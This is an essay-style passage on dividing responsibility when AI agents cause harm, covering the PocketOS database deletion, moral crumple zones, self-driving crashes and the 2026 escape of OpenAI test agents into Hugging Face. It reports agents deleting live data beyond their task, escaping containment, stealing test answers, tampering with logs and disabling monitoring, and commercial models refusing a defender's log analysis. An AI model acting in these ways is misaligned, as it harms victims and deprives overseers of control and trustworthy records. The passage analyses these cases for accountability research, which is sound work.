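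Almost any of these precautions would have prevented all or most of the loss, so asking who caused it doesn't settle how to divide the blame. Hilbert suggests asking three questions about each party: whether the conduct was its own, whether that conduct caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share it should bear. He accepts that the third is hard to answer when several companies build one system. In the PocketOS case, it helps to separate the deletion from the size of the loss. Cursor and Anthropic are most to blame for the agent trying to delete anything during a routine task. Railway and PocketOS are more to blame for the fact that one bad request could wipe out three months of bookings.

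Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that online opinion sided against Crane. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) described in *'I broke something'* a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. Commenters on Reddit again thought the user deserved it.

### If an employee had clicked "approve"

Nobody approved the deletion. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, Crane was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing. He was formally a human on the loop, but the deletion was a single request that took nine seconds.

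Suppose instead that Cursor had paused and a PocketOS developer had clicked "approve". She would have seen a command to Railway containing the word "volumeDelete" and a long ID. The command didn't show that the volume held live data or that deleting it would also delete the backups.

Her click would help Cursor, which could point out that it had asked. It would help Anthropic a little, since a cautious model should ask first. PocketOS would find it harder to say that the agent had acted on its own. Railway's position would hardly change, because the request would have been just as irreversible.

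The developer's share of the blame depends on what the prompt showed her. She was careless not to question why a credential problem called for deleting anything, but most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that were more obviously dangerous. If the prompt had included a warning that the command would permanently delete the live database and every backup, and she had approved it anyway, she would deserve much more of the blame.

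She could also have stopped the deletion, but her approval doesn't undo any of the earlier choices. Even so, news reports might well have described an employee who deleted her company's database.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology, and Elish says this can happen by accident as well as by design.

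One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error. She accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the designers had given them misleading readings, and managers had put up with a clogging pipe for weeks rather than shut the reactor down.

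Rules can set up the same pattern in advance. American aviation law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people handle sudden handovers badly. A failed handover then counts as the pilot's failure. An approval prompt could have the same effect, because it works as designed if it appears and waits for an answer, even if no one could tell from it what would happen.

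Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software fault made the machine show that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have seen the fault, and that investigators had already traced it when the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. Her theory therefore predicts misplaced blame mainly where news spreads quickly and the operator seems, in hindsight, to have had a choice. She chose a few well-known accidents to illustrate the theory, so they don't show how common misplaced blame is.

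### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. In 2019, a county prosecutor had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

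Vasquez had more control than the term "moral crumple zone" suggests, although her case is often treated as a textbook example. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact while travelling at 45 miles an hour. She was therefore roughly 113 metres ahead. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly needs about 60 metres to stop from that speed. Vasquez might have seen Herzberg later than the sensors did, but the board's investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). Vasquez had been looking down at her phone, and looked up about one second before the crash.

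Uber had made it more likely that the operator would be distracted, and more dangerous if she was. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. About 1.3 seconds before impact, the software determined that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber relied on the operator to do it and, Fortune (2018) reports, had not designed the system to alert her.

The NTSB's full report also describes decisions Uber made months earlier. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. But managers rarely checked the in-car videos unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found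 no sign that anyone ever checked Vasquez's.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, left Volvo's braking on, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also simulated the crash with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before impact and avoided Herzberg. The second operator and Volvo's braking had both been available before the crash, though these changes don't prove that Uber should have known better in 2017.

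The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Its chairman, quoted by Insurance Journal (2019), called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company. The investigators therefore divided the blame, and Uber paid a civil settlement, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez. Elish's idea fits the criminal case and the first days of news coverage, when Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault.

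*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in Vasquez's position to respond instantly. She had more time than that, but she had the harder task of watching, shift after shift, a car that usually needed no help. She was at fault for picking up the phone, but so was Uber for building a safety system that assumed nobody would.

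### A jury divides the fault

In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a jury had to decide what percentage of the blame to assign to a driver and to Tesla. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

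Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had taken his eyes off the road and overridden the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla.

The jury set compensation at $129 million, and Tesla's 33% share was about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee's share of the compensation would have been about $86 million, but he had settled with the plaintiffs beforehand and was not a defendant. Tesla owed nearly twice the total compensation, despite having a third of the fault, because punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved as well as on its share of the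 harm.

Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla said a pretrial agreement capped punitive damages at three times its $42.6 million share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. The plaintiffs read the agreement differently.

One jury's percentages of blame do not bind the next, and juries don't explain them. But the verdict shows that a supervisor's obvious carelessness doesn't necessarily end the case against the company whose product she was supervising. A developer that advertises strong guardrails on its AI agents, while relying on users to read every prompt, could face a similar argument.

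### When nobody is in the driver's seat

A passenger in a driverless taxi does not control the car, so there is no operator to blame. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. The human driver was responsible for the first collision, and Cruise was responsible for everything its car did. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal investigators a false report.

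Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets general rules for who is responsible when a car drives itself. Before a car can count as self-driving, a regulator has to authorise it, and a named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must take responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". She cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while the authorised feature is on, though she is still responsible for matters such as insurance. If she has to take over, the car issues a "transition demand" and must give her enough time to respond. Her immunity ends when that time runs out. On journeys where nobody in the car has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the vehicle.

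The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold or falsify certain safety information, and it restricts advertising that could make people think an unauthorised car drives itself. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer compensates victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to say how well it works.

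The Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. Its immunity applies only once a regulator has decided that the car can drive safely without a person watching, and neither of their cars had that approval. A driver who supervises a less capable system remains responsible for everything. The person who approves an AI agent's actions is usually in the same position as that driver.

Two parts of the scheme could still work for software. One is the transition demand. A company could agree not to hold an employee responsible for an agent's actions until the agent has asked for her decision, explained what is at stake and given her time to check. The other is naming the responsible company before anything goes wrong, which would spare victims some of the work of finding it.

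Authorisation is harder to copy for AI agents. Driving is one task, and the authorised company controls most of what determines how the car drives. At PocketOS, Cursor supplied the tool, another company supplied the model, Railway supplied the storage, and the customer left the token within the agent's reach. If Cursor had been the only responsible entity, it would have had to answer for the lack of an undo button that Railway had not provided and Cursor could not add.

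### How people assign blame

Experiments suggest that people blame the human too readily, at least in some situations. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When a person and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that this would make juries too lenient towards faulty automation.

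In *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid* (2022), Beckers and colleagues found that participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash, but still blamed the driver most. This is close to what Elish describes, and it suggests that explaining to the public how hard it is to take over would not be enough to correct the way they assign blame.

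By contrast, Liu and Du, in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human-Automation Cooperation* (2022), found that people reacted more harshly to a crash caused by the automation than to a similar one caused by the human, and put more responsibility on the automation and its creators. The results may differ because people seem to judge a machine more harshly when it fails alone than when a person nearby also failed. If so, a company that adds a nominal reviewer gains some protection from public blame whenever the reviewer misses something. All three studies used short written scenarios about cars, so applying their findings to office software takes some guesswork.

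Blaming the software can also let people escape blame. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that engineers call a system "autonomous" when it runs without instructions at every step, while philosophers in Kant's tradition use the word for a being that can give itself moral rules. When a company attributes a failure to its system's autonomy, they say, the engineering term takes on the moral weight of the philosophical one, and attention moves away from the people who set the permissions and approved the deployment.

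Delegating to a machine can also affect behaviour beforehand. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so participants could earn more by lying. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they set a goal, anywhere between accuracy and profit, for a machine that reported on their behalf, only 12 to 16 percent chose full honesty. They could favour profit without explicitly telling the machine to lie. In further experiments, language models usually carried out openly dishonest instructions, while most people given the same instructions did not fully comply.

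Participants in these experiments played for small sums in a game with no obvious victim. But the finding is relevant to a manager who tells an invoice agent to "keep cash in the business as long as possible" and later learns that it has been inventing disputes with suppliers. She never asked for that, but vague instructions are easier to give when someone else works out the details, so the vagueness should not excuse her much.

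### When it is fair to hold a supervisor responsible

It is fair to blame a supervisor for missing an error if she knew enough to recognise it and had time to act, the authority to refuse and a workable way to intervene. The cases above differ on all four conditions.

| Supervisor | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Way to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators at Three Mile Island | Misleading readings | Hours | Limited, in Elish's account | Yes, but with poor information |
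| Vasquez in Tempe | Available if she had watched the road | Probably enough | Yes | Brake and steering wheel |
| Crane watching the agent | None before the request | Seconds at most | Yes | None that worked in time |
| The imagined PocketOS approver | The command but not its effect | As long as she liked | Yes | Yes |

The conditions need a qualification, because a person who makes herself unable to respond can be blamed for that earlier choice. Vasquez did not know that Herzberg was in the road, but only because she had looked away. By the same reasoning, a manager who gives a clerk 200 approvals to finish by lunchtime can be blamed when she doesn't read them.

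Baum and colleagues argue that a person can owe an explanation without being at fault, so a supervisor whose position fails these conditions may still have to explain what she did. They also argue that the principal's duty to set good rules exists alongside other people's duties. The deployer must assign a competent overseer and the provider must supply a system that people can oversee, and one party's failure does not cancel another's duty. They think the usual problem is too many responsible parties rather than none, and that people should delay using a system that nobody can properly oversee. Their argument doesn't settle how much of the blame each party should bear.

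One objection to excusing supervisors is that it will make them careless. If the clerk knows her employer will take the blame for anything she misses, she has less reason to phone the supplier. Köbis and colleagues' results give this some indirect support, since their participants behaved worse when they acted through a machine.

However, blame can improve supervision only as far as the supervisor is able to check the work. Suppose 1 percent of payments are wrong, and checking each payment carefully takes effort that the clerk values at $2. With a clear prompt, careful checking raises the share of errors she catches from 15 to 75 percent. If each missed error costs her $400 in lost pay or standing, checking is worth 0.01 × 0.60 × $400 = $2.40 to her, which is more than the effort, so she does it. With a prompt that shows only a raw command, careful checking might raise her catch rate from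 15 to 20 percent and be worth only 20 cents. Her employer would have to raise the penalty above $4,000 to make her check, and she would probably respond by refusing every payment that looked at all unusual or by finding another job.

Uber's experience also suggests that penalties have little effect when violations are unlikely to be detected. Uber could fire operators for using a phone, and it fired nine, but an operator was unlikely to be caught unless a colleague reported her. The camera with a chime made detection nearly certain and warned the operator while she could still respond.

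Aviation has found a compromise that keeps some individual responsibility. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional rule violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, but the protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. A company could treat its supervisors the same way. If a clerk reported that she had approved a payment without understanding it, she would face no punishment, and the company would learn that its prompts were unclear. The company would still hold her responsible if she had let a script click "approve" for her while she was away.

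## Agents that act without a supervisor, and how their acts are traced

When an agent acts without a supervisor, no record of approval shows who let it act. An injured outsider has to trace the harm back to a person or company. She may identify everyone involved and find that blaming any of them seems unfair, or she may never learn whose agent it was.

### The responsibility gap and the abundance reply

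The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. As Krook (2026) summarises his argument in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but a machine that learns can behave in ways its manufacturer could not foresee. The manufacturer then has too little control to be fairly held responsible. Matthias concludes that society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. Krook extends this argument to AI agents. Neither the user who wrote the prompt nor the developer can predict how the agent will carry it out, and the agent has no legal personhood and no guilty mind.

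Maximilian Kiener argues the opposite in *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance*. He thinks many people are usually responsible for a harm that AI causes, and that the practical difficulty is dealing with so many of them. People chose the training data, released the model, connected it to live accounts and decided how closely to watch it.

The two views differ over what a person must have controlled to be responsible for an agent's error. If she must have controlled the particular act, almost every unsupervised error falls into the gap, but few do if she only needs to have controlled the conditions that made such an act likely. People mostly judge each other by the second standard. For example, a landlord who never services the boiler is to blame when it leaks, even though he had no idea when it would.

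There is an abundance of responsibility for most of the errors that have made the news. New York City offered business owners a chatbot called MyCity, which told them they could take a cut of workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. Farrar (2026) points out in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that nobody at City Hall had programmed those answers. But the city had chosen to give legal guidance through software that can invent facts. The deletion at PocketOS also followed from choices by several companies.

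The gap is a better description when everyone took reasonable care and the agent still caused a kind of harm nobody had reason to expect. It also fits some cases of what Krook calls the "many hands" problem, where a bad outcome results from many people's small contributions. If forty employees each made a minor and defensible decision, all forty may owe an explanation, but none deserves much blame. The victim can still be compensated, because the law can hold the company liable without finding any employee at fault.

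### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI (2026) says the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and took them from its systems.

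Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and nobody reviewed their actions before they took effect. But staff had noticed warning signs for weeks, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents start leaving each other messages in a shared software service. An internal team sees some of the messages and some forbidden internet access. |
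| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test. The on-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone or something has taken administrator control of the service, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests. |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
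| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare records and connect the attack to OpenAI. |

Few people would have predicted this particular attack, which fits Matthias's argument. But by early July OpenAI knew that its agents could get around their restrictions, and it continued testing after fixing the flaws it had found. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner. It also says that its incident response leaders did not understand in early July what the agents' messages meant. So the company had some of the relevant knowledge, but the people who could have acted on it did not. This is good evidence that the company was responsible, but not that any one employee was.

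Some security researchers blamed human error in setting up the test environment and doubted that the agents had "escaped". The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* argues that what OpenAI owes depends on this distinction. The distinction probably matters less than the article claims, because in either case OpenAI chose the test, the environment and the amount of monitoring.

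OpenAI did not deny that the agents were its own. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said OpenAI had got in touch to take responsibility, according to SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. OpenAI shut down the research model that had done most of the damage, hired outside security advisers, and worked with METR and Redwood Research on an independent assessment of the models' behaviour. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He also asked OpenAI for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

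Fifteen states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, and on 16 November California sued it for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The complaint says about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Wells's *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines".

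OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The state's other requests could cost much more. It wants the court to make OpenAI change how it works, repay money, and give up any profits from the practices in question.

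### How the attack was linked to OpenAI

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events recording what the agents did. The company used the log to reconstruct the timeline of the attack and list the stolen credentials. It still could not tell which model was behind the attack, or whether that model ran on a commercial service or on the attacker's own computers.

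OpenAI found the link while investigating an alert of its own. Its agents had stored files on an outside service, and those files included Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

Tracing the agents' acts therefore took the victim's records, the owner's records and an owner willing to compare them. A criminal gang would not have called, and neither would a company that kept no logs, since it might never have known that its agents were involved.

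### Where a chain of agents loses its owner

The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to one company. An agent's acts are harder to trace when a task passes between companies. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Farrar that one agent may split a person's task among thousands of specialised subagents, making the chain of decisions hard to reconstruct.

Suppose a finance manager asks the invoice agent to find out whether a new supplier is financially sound.

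| Hand-off | What the records show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The manager instructs the invoice agent | Her account and her exact words | Nothing yet |
| The invoice agent starts three copies of itself | One login that all the copies share | Which copy did what |
| One copy asks a credit-research firm's agent for help | A customer number and a request for "all available data" | The manager's purpose and any limits she set |
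| The firm's agent starts temporary agents on a rented server | The server's internet address | The customer and, once the agents shut down, their own logs |
| A temporary agent enters the supplier's private files with a password it found online | A normal login by one of the supplier's employees | Any sign that an agent was involved |

The supplier has to start from the last row, where the evidence points to its own employee. If it traces the act back to the research firm, the firm can say it was filling an ordinary order. The manager can truthfully say she only asked a question.

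The shared login in the second row is realistic, because OpenAI deliberately gave many of its test runs the same credential for the software service that the agents later misused. Even if companies properly record 99 percent of hand-offs, a job with 1,000 of them will have about ten gaps in its record.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a similar case at home. A user accepts an agent's offer to speed up her internet connection, and three months later the FBI tells her that her network has been using a defence contractor's network. Seventeen copies of the agent had worked on the problem, along with models from several other companies. Some of those models no longer exist, and nobody claims the model that authorised the change.

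A chain can also end with a person. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where agents hire people for physical errands. One agent advertised for somebody to meet its user outside a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. If an agent hired a courier this way to move stolen goods, the police would find the courier first, though he might know less than anyone else involved about what he was carrying. Krook proposes holding both users and hired workers strictly liable for commonly known risks. This could be as unfair to the workers as blaming a supervisor for an error she could not have noticed.

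### Teams in which no agent is in charge

People in groups are often slower to deal with a problem because each assumes somebody else will. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of AI agents behaved less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks, and that diffusion of responsibility explained much of the difference. Agents in teams made fewer checks and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on.

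Letting the agents talk to each other might not solve this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared stolen credentials in their messages, and OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes of the incident.

A deployer could instead assign one agent to watch for safety problems. That agent could not compensate anyone, but it might make tracing easier, because an investigator would know which agent should have noticed the problem and could start with its log.

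### What tracing needs

To trace an act to a person, an investigator needs to know which agent did it, who authorised that agent, what they authorised it to do, and what it actually did. Somebody must also be able to read the records.

Engineers have made the most progress on identity. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main standards. The Model Context Protocol sets out how agents connect to tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol sets out how they communicate with each other. OAuth 2.1 lets a user give software limited access to an account without sharing a password, and SPIFFE gives a running program an identity that other programs can verify. Products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID help a company keep track of its own agents. In 2026 the American standards agency NIST began work on standards for agents, including their identity and authorisation.

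Blycha and colleagues argue that these tools can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that permission was valid. PocketOS's agent, for example, deleted the database with a genuine token that nobody had meant it to use. Blycha and colleagues propose a public registry that ties each agent to a legal person, with machine-readable legal terms that software checks before each act. They are promoting their own design, but they acknowledge that one of its limits is that some participants stay outside it.

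*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) makes a simpler proposal to add a signed "delegation token" to existing login systems, recording which user authorised which agent and within what limits. In the supplier example, the research firm's agent would have received the manager's limits along with the request. This works only if every service in the chain passes the token on and refuses agents that lack one, whereas the supplier's files would have opened for anyone with the password.

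The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. A victim who discovers the harm in the eighth month may therefore find that the company has lawfully deleted the logs. Like the Act's oversight duties, these rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they would probably never cover the invoice agent. Logs for remote biometric identification must also identify the people who verified each match, but the Act does not generally require other systems' logs to name whoever authorised an action.

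Logs are useful only if the agent cannot change them. OpenAI found that during the tests its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their own outputs and message logs to hide that they had cheated. According to Boone, California's complaint refers to an October report in which OpenAI said agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A deployer should therefore store the logs where the agent cannot write to them, and preferably where the agent's user can't either.

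Reading the logs also takes work. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 140 hours to read the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log. Hugging Face used AI agents instead, and says they finished in hours what would normally take days. It first tried commercial models, which refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. An investigator who relies on an AI summary of a log can also suffer from automation bias, so she should check the most important entries against the original log.

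### The owner and the agent

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems that people often confuse. "Thin" identification connects an agent's action to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identification tells the agents themselves apart, as lasting units with consistent goals.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI solved the thin problem within days of the disclosure. The thick problem is much harder. Hundreds of agents running on two models took part, sharing tools and stolen credentials. On 19 July, agents based on another model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control at OpenAI. One could count each agent as a culprit, which gives 700, or each model, which gives two, or treat them all as a single group whose members kept changing.

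Hugging Face does not need to know which agent caused the harm to claim compensation, because all of the agents were OpenAI's. Arbel and colleagues think identifying the agent will matter as agents run for longer with less monitoring. An agent may then do harm that its owner could not reasonably have prevented, so they want the law to deter the agent directly, for instance by taking money it needs for its goals. The penalty would work only if it fell on the right agent.

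This assumes that agents pursue stable goals and will avoid acts that could later lose them resources. The agents in OpenAI's test were trying to solve their immediate task, and a fine due next year might not have changed what they did. For now, the lack of reliable ways to identify agents is the more urgent problem, because without them a victim may have no one to claim from.

### Remedies for agents nobody controls

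*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that raises money, pays for its own servers, and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Suppose it then sends out a false warning that Brandt, the supplier from the earlier example, is insolvent, and Brandt loses €50,000. Even with perfect records, Brandt could trace the agent only to its dead owner, or to heirs who had never heard of it.

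No such case has reached the courts, but the technical obstacles may be shrinking. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 report from Anthropic that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

Weinstock and his colleagues Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain take their answer from medieval English animal law. They sort AI systems by how dangerous the systems are and whether anyone can answer for them.

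| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody can answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | A Pomeranian, such as New York's chatbot. The owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims. | A fox, such as an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed. The law mostly tolerates it. |
| High risk | A pit bull, such as software that helps prioritise emergency patients. The owner faces closer regulation and is liable for harm. | A wolf, such as a network of agents that earn money and create more agents. Medieval communities set out to eliminate wolves. |

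The scheme helps a regulator decide where to focus, but an owner can turn a pit bull into a wolf by losing control of it. Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario, although OpenAI owned the agents and shut them down. If escaping made an agent ownerless, the most careless owners would avoid liability. The law would have to hold the last owner responsible, which is close to California's position in its lawsuit and to AB 316, the state's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy. Brandt would still get nothing, because eliminating a wolf doesn't compensate anyone.

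Arbel and colleagues propose a company, the "A-corp", that people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A digital certificate would prove that an action was the A-corp's, and the agent in charge could pass limited permissions to others. Because an A-corp's money and computing power would be at risk, Arbel and colleagues expect its managers to share control only with agents that have the same goals. They also expect badly run A-corps to go out of business.

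If the agent that harmed Brandt had belonged to an A-corp, Brandt could sue the A-corp and might recover the €50,000, if it had that much. The owners would be responsible only where they could reasonably have prevented the harm, so people might put risky agents in A-corps with almost no assets. A minimum capital requirement would help prevent this. Agents that do not use their certificate are harder to deal with. A supplier can refuse an order that lacks one, but an agent needs nobody's consent to commit a break-in or send a defamatory email. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough and discuss legal mandates. A mandate could cut off agents that rent computing power openly, but not those running on stolen or private machines.

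Leibo and colleagues prefer to give some agents limited legal personhood. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up, so an agent could face penalties without having the right to vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. They draw on maritime law, which lets claimants sue a ship itself and lets a court arrest it and sell it to pay them if the owner does not appear. A court could similarly seize the money in the agent's account for Brandt and "arrest" its software.

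A court can seize a ship, which is valuable and can be in only one port at a time. An agent can copy itself and move its money before the court acts, and the software left behind may be worth nothing. Legal personhood could also protect people who should be liable. A company could let an agent with almost no money take the risks and then tell victims to sue the agent. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, but the EU never created one. Limited personhood seems most defensible when an agent has no owner, and a court would have to be sure of that before holding the agent liable in an owner's place.

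*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes preventing harm by designing agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when their principals tell them to. There is some evidence that design makes a difference. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

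But an agent can obey every law it has learned and still make mistakes. The one that warned people about Brandt, for example, treated the warning as true. Refusal also depends on the agent's training and the software around it, so it is least reliable in an agent that its owner no longer controls. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can try to remove its refusals with further training.

Compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that victims can be compensated. Many countries require drivers to have it, and a similar rule for agents would go beyond the voluntary cover that a few insurers now sell. Each deployer would have to insure an agent before connecting it to a bank or an email service. Insurers would then have a reason to insist that agents have identities and logs, which they could use to recover money from whoever was at fault.

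The dead man's agent would stop paying premiums, or would never have had a policy. Britain has the same problem with drivers, and its Motor Insurers' Bureau uses a levy on insurers to compensate the victims of uninsured and untraced ones. If a million insured agents shared the cost of €20 million a year in untraceable harm, each policy would cost €20 more a year. If such a fund covered purely financial losses, Brandt could claim from it without finding out whose agent had sent the warning.

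The main objection is that careful deployers would pay for the harm done by careless or criminal ones, who would have no more reason to behave than before. Agents also differ from cars in that thousands of deployers may use the same model, so a bad update could make all their agents fail in the same week. An insurer that priced each policy as a separate risk might then be unable to pay the claims.
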